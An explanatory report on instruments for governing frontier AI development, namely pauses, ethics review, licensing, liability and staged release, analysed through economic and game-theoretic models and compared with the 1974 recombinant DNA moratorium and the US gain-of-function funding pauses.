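# Pauses, ethics review and licensing as instruments for governing AI development

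## The five instruments and the incentives they are meant to change

A frontier model is one of the most generally capable AI models of its time. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and they compete for customers, staff and investors. Frontier models write software and speed up scientific research. They can also help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and many researchers fear that developers will lose control of more capable ones. Governments, professions and companies have tried or proposed five main ways to limit these dangers: pauses, ethics review, licensing, liability and staged release.

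The five instruments differ in what they require of a developer and when they apply. A developer first trains a model, using weeks or months of computing to give it its abilities, and then releases it to users. Any harm mostly occurs after release, though a model can also do damage inside the company or during a test.

### Before training, before release, after harm

A pause is a temporary stop to training, research or deployment (putting a model to use, inside or outside the company). A company can pause alone. A moratorium is a pause that an authority or a profession declares, and a ban is a prohibition with no planned end date. Pauses can come at any stage, and one of Anthropic's came before training. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company put off the first large training stage of its next model from November 2026 to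 January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks.

In an ethics review, people outside the project team examine a project's likely harms. They may or may not have the power to stop it. Review can do the most before the work starts, because reviewers who first see a finished paper or a trained model can ask for a warning or a missing paragraph but are too late to prevent the work itself.

Under licensing, the law forbids training, release or both until an authority permits them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), included testing and auditing among five principles for American legislation. His plan would let a regulator forbid the release of a model that proved too dangerous, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). That comes close to a licence but is weaker, because a licensing rule for releases would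 block all of them until an authority approved.

Staged release works during the release itself. The developer gives access first to few users, then to more, as evidence about harm comes in.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. Unlike the other four instruments, it takes effect only after harm has occurred, but its purpose is to prevent harm, since a developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them.

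### Why a developer may take too much risk

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people other than those who make a decision and profit from it. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss, while the developer has already collected its subscription fees. This gives even a developer with no competitors a reason to be less careful than society would like.

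Competition supplies another. Testing costs money and time, and a careful firm loses ground to a fast one. An early formal model, *To regulate or not* (2019), has exactly this structure: developers who follow safety procedures pay a cost that the others avoid, and they also advance more slowly. When one company cuts its testing, the rest come under pressure to match it. All of them may then end up spending less on safety than they would themselves prefer, with roughly the same positions in the race as before, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the trap. (Developers may also take more risk because they honestly think it smaller than other people do, but the externality and the race operate even where everyone agrees on the odds.)

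It is hard to say how much each cause contributes, but Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, shows how to separate them. In this economic model, three labs choose how much of their computing power to devote to making their AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the stakes of all three, and a lab that reaches the most powerful AI early has better odds of winning a commercial prize. The main quantity is the hurdle, which is how much one more month of delay must lower the cumulative hazard (the monthly rate of catastrophe, added up over the whole period) for a lab to accept that month.

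If the three labs decided as one, the hurdle would be *r*, the 0.25 percent a month they lose by getting their money later. A lab that decides alone counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, so it requires three times as much added safety to accept a month's delay. With *N* labs, the hurdle becomes *Nr*, or 0.75 percent. Delay also improves the two rivals' odds of winning the prize, which adds κ(*N* − 1)π, where κ is the strength of the link between a month's head start and the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this adds 7.5 percentage points, bringing the hurdle to about 8.3 percent.

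Labs that face this hurdle finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a single shared rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6 percent. Removing only the contest for the prize lowers the chance from 75 percent to 12 percent, while removing only the externality lowers it to 33 percent.

These figures depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a published scenario, assumed that racing labs put half of their computing power into research, and chose κ so that racing at this speed would be rational. The contest matters so much partly because of these choices. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the externality explains more of the gap than the contest does, averaged over the two orders in which one can remove them. In either case the two causes multiply each other, because a lab that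 ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times the weight to every private advantage of speed, including the prize.

### A race between two developers

A much smaller example is enough to compare the instruments. Two developers each choose care or speed. In each cell of the table, the first number is the firm's earnings and the second is its rival's.

| | Rival careful | Rival fast |
|---|---|---|
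| **Firm careful** | 10, 10 | 3, 15 |
| **Firm fast** | 15, 3 | 6, 6 |

If the rival is careful, the firm earns 10 by being careful and 15 by moving fast. If the rival moves fast, the firm earns 3 by being careful and 6 by moving fast. The firm therefore earns more by moving fast whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both move fast and earn 6 each, although both could have earned 10 by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents a similar matrix in order to dispute it, and warns against reading much into the numbers beyond their order.

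The table counts only the two firms' payoffs. If each fast firm also imposed an expected loss of 8 on the public, two fast firms would earn 12 between them while the public would lose 16. The firms would still choose speed, because they bear none of that loss.

If one firm pauses while the other carries on, the pausing firm earns 3. That is 7 less than the 10 it would earn if both took care, and 3 less than if it raced on. OpenAI has complained of a similar disadvantage. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company said that its pause in September 2026 came at a "real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether rival labs follow comparable standards. Companies have good reason to publicize their sacrifices, but the complaint is consistent with the model. Slowing down alone also protects the public less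 than a common rule does. When one of the three labs in Gan's model slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the same rule achieves when it binds all three.

A pause that binds both firms restores 10 each, but only while it lasts. Once it ends, the 15 is available again. Even during the pause, each firm could gain 5 by secretly breaking it, so the pause is binding only if somebody checks that both firms comply.

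A penalty on speed works differently because it changes the payoffs. Against a careful rival, a fast firm now earns 15 minus the penalty, which is less than the 10 it would earn from care once the penalty exceeds 5. Against a fast rival, it earns 6 minus the penalty, which is less than the 3 it would earn from care once the penalty exceeds 3. If the penalty is above 5, both firms therefore choose care, earn 10 each and pay no penalty. If the penalty is 4, speed is still the better choice against a careful rival (11 versus 10) but not against a fast one (2 versus 3), so one firm chooses speed and the other chooses care.

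A penalty imposed only after harm must be larger still. If speed leads to an accident one time in ten, the penalty must exceed 50 for its expected cost to the firm to exceed 5. A penalty of that size is over three times the most the firm can earn, and the part a firm cannot pay does not deter it.

Three questions follow, and one can put them to any real instrument.

1. Does it make care pay better than speed? A penalty of 6 does. A pause leaves the 15 where it was.
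2. Does it bind rivals? If not, the careful firm pays for everyone. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a company statement of 30 November 2026, defends competition as a source of progress and choice, yet asks for common rules on this very ground: Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes its argument that shared standards keep the more cautious from a "competitive disadvantage".
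3. Does its effect outlast it? When a pause ends or a review board dissolves, something may remain that keeps firms careful, or nothing may.

### What an instrument can do while the incentives stay the same

An instrument that doesn't change the payoffs can still delay development, and the value of the delay depends on how the time is used. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about future dangers. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment, the work of making models pursue what their developers intend. He wants AI development slowed, but still calls stopping or pausing it infeasible and undesirable. In Gan's model, the value of delay also depends on what researchers learn. A year of safety research at the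 normal rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. If researchers learn nothing, an extra month of delay makes matters worse, because dangerous models stay in use for a month longer.

Safety work can lower the risk even if nothing is done to slow the race. Gan also tried raising every lab's safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power. The labs responded by racing harder, putting all the remaining 75 percent into capability research, but the chance of catastrophe still fell from 75 to about 54 percent. With a common rule on speed, the same safety effort lowers it to 4 percent.

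The instruments can also produce information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, recommends policies that generate evidence because the existing evidence is thin. It favours outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and systems for reporting harm after release. A review board's objections and the results of a small first release can serve the same purpose. In the example, a regulator needs a penalty above 5, but in practice someone has to find out how large the penalty must be. Publicity may also change the payoffs a little. Amodei recounts that when job candidates tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, those companies soon take an interest in it. He is not a neutral witness, and he concedes that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real".

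A pause can also make agreement possible, and the prisoner's dilemma may be too pessimistic a model here. Suppose the fast firm in the table earned 9 against a careful rival instead of 15, because the danger it creates threatens its own future profits. Each firm would then do best to be careful if its rival is careful (earning 10 rather than 9) and fast if its rival is fast (6 rather than 3), so mutual care and mutual speed would both be stable. If a pause brought both firms to mutual care, they would stay careful after it ended, even without a penalty, because neither would gain by switching to speed alone.

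Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find this pattern in a model of two firms that can change speed at any moment, while safety advances at a steady rate *g* (full speed being 1) and a disaster ends the profits of both. Write α for the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability and β for the rate at which its rival's capability erodes it. The result depends on the effective hazard, a single rate of disaster that sums up how dangerous racing is:

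- below (1 − *g*)(α − β), only racing is an equilibrium;
- between that value and (1 − *g*)α, racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria;
- above (1 − *g*)α, only restraint survives.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, the two boundaries lie at 0.5 and 1. Faster progress in safety lowers both and, on balance, makes restraint easier to sustain. Unlike real developers, the firms in this model know how dangerous the race is. Between the boundaries, a firm cannot bring about restraint just by slowing down, because the outcome depends on what its rival does next.

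*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides a little evidence on how people respond to a rival's choice. In each round, paired participants chose between a safe step forward and an unsafe one that took them one and a half times as far. The unsafe step also brought a larger immediate payoff, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a ceiling of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Raising the ceiling from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference, contrary to prediction. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. Players who had fallen behind also seemed more willing to take risks, though that result loses significance in one version of the analysis. Both patterns come from exploratory analysis done after the planned tests had failed, and a short game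 differs from real decisions in a company. Still, they fit the objection in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes the other side more likely to race.

Firms can match each other's restraint only if they can observe it. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high enough danger want to stop if and only if their rivals stop, and poor monitoring turns this into a war of attrition. Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm hide new capabilities for a fixed time before deploying them. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint then holds only if this hidden period is below a certain length, because a longer one lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before its rival can respond. A reporting duty that shortens the period can therefore sustain an agreement without a penalty.

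## An economic model of liability, testing and approval

In the example of two firms, a penalty after harm could deter because the firm knew that speed led to an accident one time in ten. With a penalty of 60, a firm that put the chance at one in a hundred would expect to lose 0.6 instead of 6, and it would race. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models this problem. A developer and the public disagree about how dangerous a new AI system is, and a small first release may provide evidence. When the danger is uncertain enough, the regulator's best policy in the model is to require a limited release and then decide whether to permit the product or withdraw it. This works better than either making the developer pay for harm or taxing the harm in advance.

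### When the developer releases and when society would

The model has *N* households and one developer, which has already built its system. In each of two periods, the developer decides how many licences to sell, at most one to a household. A licence is worth *b* to its user, after subtracting any harm the user expects from it, and the developer charges exactly *b* because it has no competitor. Each licence also harms every household, whether or not it uses the system, for instance by making fraud easier. Nobody knows how large this harm is. Society expects it to be *s* per household for each licence, and the developer expects *d*, which is smaller. The last symbol, χ, is the developer's own exposure: 0 if it suffers none of the harm, 1 if it suffers as much as a single household. (The letters *b*, *s* and *d* stand in for longer expressions in the paper.)

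Without regulation, the developer releases to everyone in the first period if

χ*d* ≤ *b*.

Economists compare this with the choice of a planner, an imaginary decision-maker who counts everybody's gains and losses. The planner releases to everyone if

(*N* + χ)*s* ≤ *b*.

The planner counts harm to all the households and starts from a higher estimate of it. With 100 households, a *b* of 10 and χ = 0, the planner tolerates an expected harm of up to 0.1 per household, while the developer tolerates any amount. Even with χ = 1, the developer would accept an expected harm of up to 10 per household, about a hundred times the planner's limit.

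Above these limits, both would rather sell to a few households first and observe the results. An unregulated developer tests this way only if it expects to suffer enough of the harm itself. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of the kind of release they model.

### Why full liability fails when beliefs differ

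Under full liability, the developer pays all the households for the harm they suffer. It then releases if (*N* + χ)*d* ≤ *b*, which is the planner's condition with the developer's estimate in place of society's. If the two estimates are the same, the developer makes all the same decisions as the planner, including how many households to test on.

Now let society expect a harm of 0.2 per household for each licence, while the developer expects 0.05 and suffers none of it itself.

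| | Expected cost per licence | Price | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, no liability | 0 | 10 | Full release |
| Developer, full liability | 100 × 0.05 = 5 | 10 | Full release |
| Developer, full liability, society's belief | 100 × 0.2 = 20 | 10 | No full release |
| Planner | 100 × 0.2 = 20 | 10 | No full release |

The developer sells 100 licences for a total of 1,000 and expects to pay 500 in damages. If society's estimate is right, it will pay 2,000 on average and lose 1,000. The households will be compensated if the developer can find the money, but the prospect of paying did not prevent the release.

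A court could try to correct for this by multiplying the damages. This developer would hold back once it had to pay more than twice the harm. But double damages would also stop a developer that shares society's view from releasing a system with an expected harm of 0.06, although the social cost of 6 is below the benefit of 10. The right multiple depends on what each developer believes, and no multiple deters a developer that expects no harm.

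### Why a tax set in advance fails

A tax based on society's estimate seems to avoid the difficulty, because the developer must pay 20 per licence whatever it believes. It would make no profit selling at 10, so it would not release to everyone. (If the developer suffers some of the harm itself, the tax must also correct for its underestimate of that part.) A tax can also produce the right decision in the second period, by charging nothing if the system has turned out to be worth having and taking the whole price if it has not.

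The tax fails to produce the right size of test. A developer may accept a loss on a few licences to learn whether it can sell to everybody later, and an optimistic developer expects a favourable result. In the model, a release to µ households produces evidence with probability (µ/κ)^α, where κ is the number of households needed to be certain of learning something and α, between 0 and 1, governs how quickly the probability rises with the first few users. The value of that evidence depends on the weight of the second period relative to the first.

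For example, suppose the harm per household from each licence is either zero or 0.4. Society thinks the two are equally likely, which gives its estimate of 0.2. The developer puts the chance of harm at one in eight, which gives 0.05. Let κ be 100 and α be ½, give both periods equal weight, and assume that any evidence that arrives reveals which level of harm is the true one.

- For society, each test licence costs 10 on balance (a harm of 20 less the benefit of 10). Good news is worth 1,000 in the second period and has an even chance of being true, so evidence is worth 500. The best test covers about 6 households and has a 25 percent chance of producing evidence.
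- For the developer, each test licence also costs 10, the tax of 20 less the price. But it thinks good news has a chance of seven in eight, so evidence is worth 875 to it. It would test on about 19 households.

The larger test cuts the expected gain, by society's estimate, from 62.5 to about 27, because it exposes the public to more harm than the additional evidence is worth.

Raising the tax to 27.5 would reduce this developer's test to 6 households, but a developer that shares society's view would then test on only 2. A regulator who knew each developer's belief could set each one's tax accordingly. However, beliefs are private, and the optimistic developer has an incentive to misreport its own, since claiming to share society's view would reduce its tax from 27.5 to 20. The best single tax is therefore an average across developers and is generally wrong for each.

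### Limited release, then a decision

A regulator that limits licences does not need to know what developers believe. It calculates the best size of the test from society's estimate alone and, in the example, allows the developer to sell about 6 licences. Every developer wants to sell at least that many, since a licence brings in 10 and the harm falls on others, so they all sell the full number permitted. In the second period, the regulator allows the developer to sell to everyone if the evidence shows no harm. If the evidence shows a harm of 0.4, each licence would cost society 40, and the regulator orders the system off the market. If the test has produced no evidence, the expected cost is still 20, and the system also stays off the market. When the initial estimate is below the limit of 0.1, the regulator permits full release without a test.

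The comparison is with ordinary taxes that charge the same amount for every licence. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a tax could copy the limit by confiscating the developer's revenue whenever it sold any other number of licences. Such a tax would in effect be a quota. The limit also leaves the developer with an incentive to release fully in the first period, since it would earn 1,000 from doing so and about 60 from the test. It holds back only because the regulator can enforce the limit.

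"Optimal" here means optimal by society's estimate of the harm, but the developer's estimate may be the right one. If the harm really is 0.05, the social cost of a licence is 5, and society gives up a net gain of 5 on every licence it withholds. The test can prevent this mistake only when it produces evidence, which in the example happens one time in four. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well where developers know much more than regulators and the two largely agree about the risk. They see the American reliance on lawsuits as suited to those conditions, and European testing requirements and bans as suited to cases where developers and regulators disagree.

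### What changed between 2023 and 2026

In the first version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) recommended combining mandatory testing with liability, and found that approval by a regulator was not enough. In their model, the developer also chose how novel to make its system. A more novel system was worth more to users, but its harm was harder to predict. A regulator could keep a harmful system off the market after the test, but the developer still aimed for more novelty than the planner would because it gave less weight to harm to others.

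Liability corrected that choice, and a developer that could pay any amount of damages needed no other regulation. But a developer that could lose no more than its revenue was too ready to release without a test, because others would bear part of a very large loss. This cap no longer mattered after a test, because a developer that knew the damages would exceed its revenue would earn nothing by selling and would withdraw the system, as the planner would. Mandatory testing plus liability therefore came close to the best outcome without requiring the developer to apply for approval. The test was wasteful only for systems safe enough to release without one. In Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don’ts of Regulating AI* (2024), Rebelo compares testing minor changes to running a new clinical trial because an aspirin has changed colour.

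In the 2023 version, the developer and society shared the same beliefs, and a test on a few households fully revealed the harm. The 2026 version gives them different beliefs, which undermines liability. It also makes a larger test more likely to produce evidence, so test size becomes a choice, and taxes lead to the wrong one. The abstract first mentioned disagreement in the September 2024 revision, and the March 2025 version already proposed the two-stage rule.

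Approval was insufficient in the 2023 model because it came after the developer had decided what to build. The 2026 model, however, begins with a system that already exists. It leaves out the choice of novelty, so it cannot show that approval is sufficient when developers still make that choice. Under liability, even an optimistic developer counts 5 of the 20 in social cost, instead of none. There is therefore a good case for keeping liability alongside approval, to restrain what developers attempt.

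### Whether a release can be undone, and what waiting teaches

The two-stage rule depends on withdrawal being possible. According to Kellogg Insight, OpenAI probably could not take back ChatGPT even if it wanted to, because the method behind it is already part of so many other applications. But even if others use the same method, a company can still switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, though it cannot recall a published method or a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) other people have downloaded.

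Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a special case in which the second period has no weight. The regulator then permits a system if its expected benefit at least equals its expected harm and forbids it otherwise, so in the example it would forbid the system without testing it. This is a rather crude way to represent irreversibility, because a small release might be impossible to undo and still provide evidence about whether to allow a large one.

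The economic model also assumes that harm is proportional to the number of users, so a test on 6 of 100 households does 6 percent of the harm of a full release. This is plausible for fraud or false information, but much less plausible for an AI model that could help one user build a biological weapon. A test group of 6 could include the one dangerous person, or include nobody dangerous and make the AI model look safer than it is. A limit on users also cannot prevent harm that an AI model does inside the company during training, before it has any users. A regulator concerned with either danger would have to act before the limited release. Guerreiro and colleagues mention red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, but they analyse only tests on users to keep the economic model simple.

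Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, instead model a technology that spreads across many sectors and whose dangers society discovers as time passes. The best course in this model is gradual adoption, typically slow at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because a mistake would do more harm. A uniform rule for all sectors helps but is generally not enough. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, they tentatively favoured a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular sectors.

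The two models have opposite implications for a pause. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, knowledge arrives with time, so society can wait and then decide with better information. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, there is no evidence without a release, so a pause would only postpone the same decision. Real developers and regulators can learn in both ways. Laboratory research can reveal some dangers before release, while others, such as how criminals will use an AI system, may become clear only once people have access to it. The value of a pause therefore depends on which kind of danger worries the regulator.

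### Whether the regulator can read the evidence

The model so far assumes that the regulator sees the test result as clearly as everyone else. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, the regulator sees only a system's outputs on a limited sample of cases, while the provider knows how it built the system. Providers pay a fee to enter the market and choose a licence that ties what they may charge to their test results. The regulator aims to set the terms so that every provider with a non-compliant system expects to lose money and stays out, while every provider with a compliant system expects to profit.

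They prove that, apart from a technical condition about borderline cases, such terms exist only if every random mixture of failing systems also fails. Many ordinary rules don't meet this condition. Suppose a system must score above 60 on each of two tasks. One system scores 100 and 40, another scores 40 and 100, and both fail. A provider that answers each request with one of the two at random averages 70 on both tasks and passes, although it has improved neither system. The regulator can tighten the rule to exclude such mixtures, but it will then turn away some providers that comply. So even when each requirement on a checklist is sensible, the regulator may be unable to enforce the checklist without letting in bad systems or keeping out good ones.

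This scheme also relies on providers knowing how good their systems are. An overconfident provider would pay the fee and enter, for the same reason that liability failed to deter the developer that expected a harm of 0.05. A direct limit on licences still binds such a provider, but the regulator must then interpret the evidence itself.

Developers may also influence the regulator. Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators are shaped to serve the firms they are meant to control. Guerreiro and colleagues call it a significant risk, but their model leaves it out. The regulator in the model sets the limit using only society's estimate. A captured regulator might use the developer's estimate instead, and in the example it would then permit immediate full release.

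### Other firms and other countries

The model has only one developer, so waiting loses it a period's revenue, but no rival can overtake it. Competition would raise the gain from early release, and a penalty would have to grow with that gain. A limit on licences would not have to change, provided the regulator could still enforce it against every firm, which gives approval an advantage over liability when firms are racing. However, the limit applies only at release. Firms could still rush training to be approved first, and accidents inside the company would remain a danger.

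A rule's effect also depends on which firm it covers. A frontier developer often sells its model to companies that adapt it for uses such as medical screening. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that a weak minimum safety standard that applies only to the adapting company can make the final product less safe. A small example using the simplest version of their model shows how. Buyers pay 2 for each unit of safety in the finished product, the two firms split this revenue equally, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

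| Minimum standard | Developer adds | Adapter adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Adapter earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Adapter 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Developer 0.6, adapter 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Without a standard, the developer contributes to safety because the product would otherwise reach a safety level of only 0.5 and sell for less. Once the law requires the adapting company to reach 0.9, the developer can contribute nothing and still collect its share of the revenue. The adapting company accepts this because it still earns a little more than it would by leaving the market. Suitable standards for both firms raise safety and both firms' earnings, because each can rely on the other's contribution.

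Laufer and colleagues find the backfiring effect across a wide range of cases, as long as, without regulation, the developer would have invested in safety and the adapting company would have made a profit. The first condition limits how far the result applies to catastrophic risk. Buyers pay for safety that protects them, such as accurate medical answers, but have less reason to pay for protecting strangers. If developers would invest nothing in that kind of safety without regulation, a weak rule cannot reduce their investment.

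A regulator's authority also ends at the border. In the 2023 version, Guerreiro and colleagues concluded that national rules are enough when the harm stays inside the country, but that countries generally need to cooperate when it crosses borders. *Regulating AI in the Grip of International Competition* (Lian and Schaab, 2026, unpublished manuscript) studies how strategic interaction between countries affects their incentives to regulate. Lancieri adds in *AI regulation* that both countries and companies use the choice of rules to protect their own interests.

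A national regulator may be too lenient if it counts only national gains and losses. Suppose, in the liability example, that the developer's home country has 40 of the 100 households and that each licence harms households in every country. The regulator compares a harm of 8 with revenue of 10 and permits the release, although the worldwide harm is 20. Another country, home to the other 60 households, can ban the system on its own territory, but every licence the developer sells elsewhere will still harm its households.

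## Two pauses in biology: recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research

The limited release in the economic model controls a product that already exists, whereas in biology, scientists and governments have stopped dangerous work before anyone had made the organism they feared. In 1974, leading geneticists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. The safety rules that followed are still in force. In 2014, the US government stopped funding some gain-of-function research, which in this debate means work that may make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. It has been rewriting its policy ever since.

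### The moratorium of 1974

By 1973, researchers could join a foreign gene to a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own) and grow it in *E. coli*. Because *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, some researchers feared that a laboratory strain carrying tumour-virus genes might infect people. In April 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg met seven other scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to discuss the danger. Their open letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, they requested a moratorium until an international conference could assess the hazards.

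The moratorium covered only part of the field. Time's *Doomsday* lists the affected experiments as those with animal tumour viruses and those that increased drug resistance or toxicity in bacteria. Researchers could continue with the rest, though the letter urged caution about putting other animal DNA into bacteria. Many scientists protested, yet the National Library of Medicine describes the moratorium as "universally observed". Scientists lost fairly little by waiting, since the moratorium lasted seven months and their rivals were waiting too.

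In February 1975, about 150 scientists met with lawyers and journalists at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The scientists agreed that most of the work could resume if each laboratory matched its precautions to the risk. The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) set out their principles. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned these into detailed guidelines.

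### How the 1976 guidelines matched containment to risk

The guidelines rated containment on two scales. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary microbiology laboratory, to P4, a sealed facility like those used for the deadliest germs. Biological containment ran from EK1 to EK3 and depended on how poorly the host bacterium would survive outside the laboratory. EK1 was a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. At EK2, no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the inserted DNA under natural conditions, and EK3 required further tests to confirm this.

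The guidelines set the required levels according to the source of the DNA. DNA from a harmless bacterium that already exchanged genes with *E. coli* needed only P1 and EK1. For DNA from primates, including humans, experimenters could use either P3 with an EK3 host or P4 with an EK2 host, so a weaker bacterium made up for a less secure laboratory. The guidelines prohibited a few kinds of experiment altogether, such as cloning genes for potent toxins.

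NIH could enforce these rules because it paid for the research. It still makes the guidelines a condition of its awards, and it requires institutions to register a biosafety committee and report serious accidents (NIH, 2026). As further experiments showed no special hazard, NIH relaxed the required containment levels from the late 1970s and exempted most of the work within a few years.

The rules did not bind private firms such as Genentech, founded in 1976, although it and other companies generally said that they complied. In 1977 and 1978, Congress considered several bills that would have covered industry but passed none.

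The rules also affected competition, as in the race to make human insulin in bacteria. Genentech and its academic partners built the gene chemically, which spared them the strictest containment. A rival group from Harvard worked with natural human DNA and had to take its experiment to a high-security laboratory in England. Genentech and its partners won. They had scientific reasons for their method as well, but the rules gave them an additional advantage.

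### Did norms or money make the moratorium hold?

The 1974 pause may have succeeded because the field was small and a single funder controlled most of the work, or because of the scientists' own norms. The timing favours norms, at least for the first seven months. NIH had no guidelines to enforce until almost two years after the letter, and nobody had threatened to withdraw a grant from a laboratory that carried on.

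It also mattered who signed the letter. Along with Berg and Baltimore, the signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, whose joint experiments the letter cites as the latest advances. The letter also cites unpublished results from several other signatories. The people asking for a delay were therefore among those best placed to benefit from going ahead, so competitors had little reason to suspect them of trying to catch up.

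But norms and funding are hard to separate in a small field. The few senior scientists who signed the letter also reviewed their colleagues' papers and grant applications, so a young researcher who defied them risked a career even without a formal penalty. Researchers could also guess that NIH would side with the Academy's committee. Both kinds of pressure were stronger because the field was so small that a laboratory could not easily do the experiments without others hearing of it.

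Later events suggest that norms weaken when researchers compete to be first. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were competing to clone the insulin gene, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. They later destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved one. Their funder had backed the written rule they broke, so funding conditions did not guarantee compliance either.

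The most reasonable reading is that norms were enough for a short pause that placed little burden on anyone, while funding made it possible to sustain rules for decades. A third episode fits this reading. In 2011, two groups altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The researchers then held to a year-long moratorium on H5N1 work, as Akst recalls in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. The field was again small, and the work later resumed.

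### Who was missing at Asilomar

Critics object that scientists at Asilomar decided a public question among themselves. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* describes the participants as "an elite group of scientists, policymakers, and journalists". The organizers also limited the agenda to laboratory accidents, leaving out biological weapons, the genetic alteration of human beings, and who would own and profit from the technology. On this view, experts defined the problem as containment because they could provide it, and solving that problem reduced the pressure to address the other issues.

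Defenders reply that the narrow agenda made agreement possible. The participants had a few days, and they disagreed strongly even about the laboratory hazards. Journalists attended and reported the arguments, which let the public debate them elsewhere. In July 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted for its own moratorium on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. A board of local residents with no expertise in the field then studied the question for months and recommended that the work proceed with some extra safeguards. The city adopted these in a 1977 ordinance that, unlike the NIH guidelines, covered private firms.

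The evidence from Cambridge supports both sides. The residents largely endorsed the scientists' rules, which suggests that a wider meeting need not have produced a worse result, but they also closed a gap the scientists had left. The questions about use are harder to dismiss, because containment can stop a bacterium from escaping but does not affect what people do with a finished product. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* describes the meeting as a watershed for regulation but calls its broader implications controversial.

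### The funding pause of 2014

The U.S. government began the gain-of-function pause after a series of accidents at federal laboratories. The White House announced it on 17 October 2014, and NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) put it into effect. The government would provide no new funding for projects that it could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy.

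Even a funder's power had limits. The U.S. government stopped existing work under federal contracts, but it only asked researchers with existing grants to pause voluntarily. It made the same request of researchers without federal money, according to Newsday's *White House halts funding for flu virus experiments*. Discover reports that 21 studies lost funding. NIH later made exceptions for 10 of them, so about half of the affected studies went ahead before the pause ended.

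NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, after more than three years (NIH, 2017). Under the new framework, the Department of Health and Human Services reviewed projects likely to create or enhance a potential pandemic pathogen, and the funding agency then made the final decision. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, reports that the department had reviewed three projects by early 2022 and approved all of them. Two dated from 2013 and had been halted by the pause. They resumed after review in 2018 and finished in 2019. The researchers on the third switched to methods that did not involve enhanced pathogens, despite having approval.

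Three reviews in about four years could mean that very little research was dangerous enough to qualify, or that agencies interpreted the definition narrowly and referred too few projects. The count doesn't show which explanation is right. It also can't be compared directly with the 21 studies of 2014, because some of those had ended or received exemptions and the new definition was different.

### The order of May 2025 and the ban that followed

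In May 2024, the White House issued a broader policy that was to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days and to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains. The replacement took more than 14 months.

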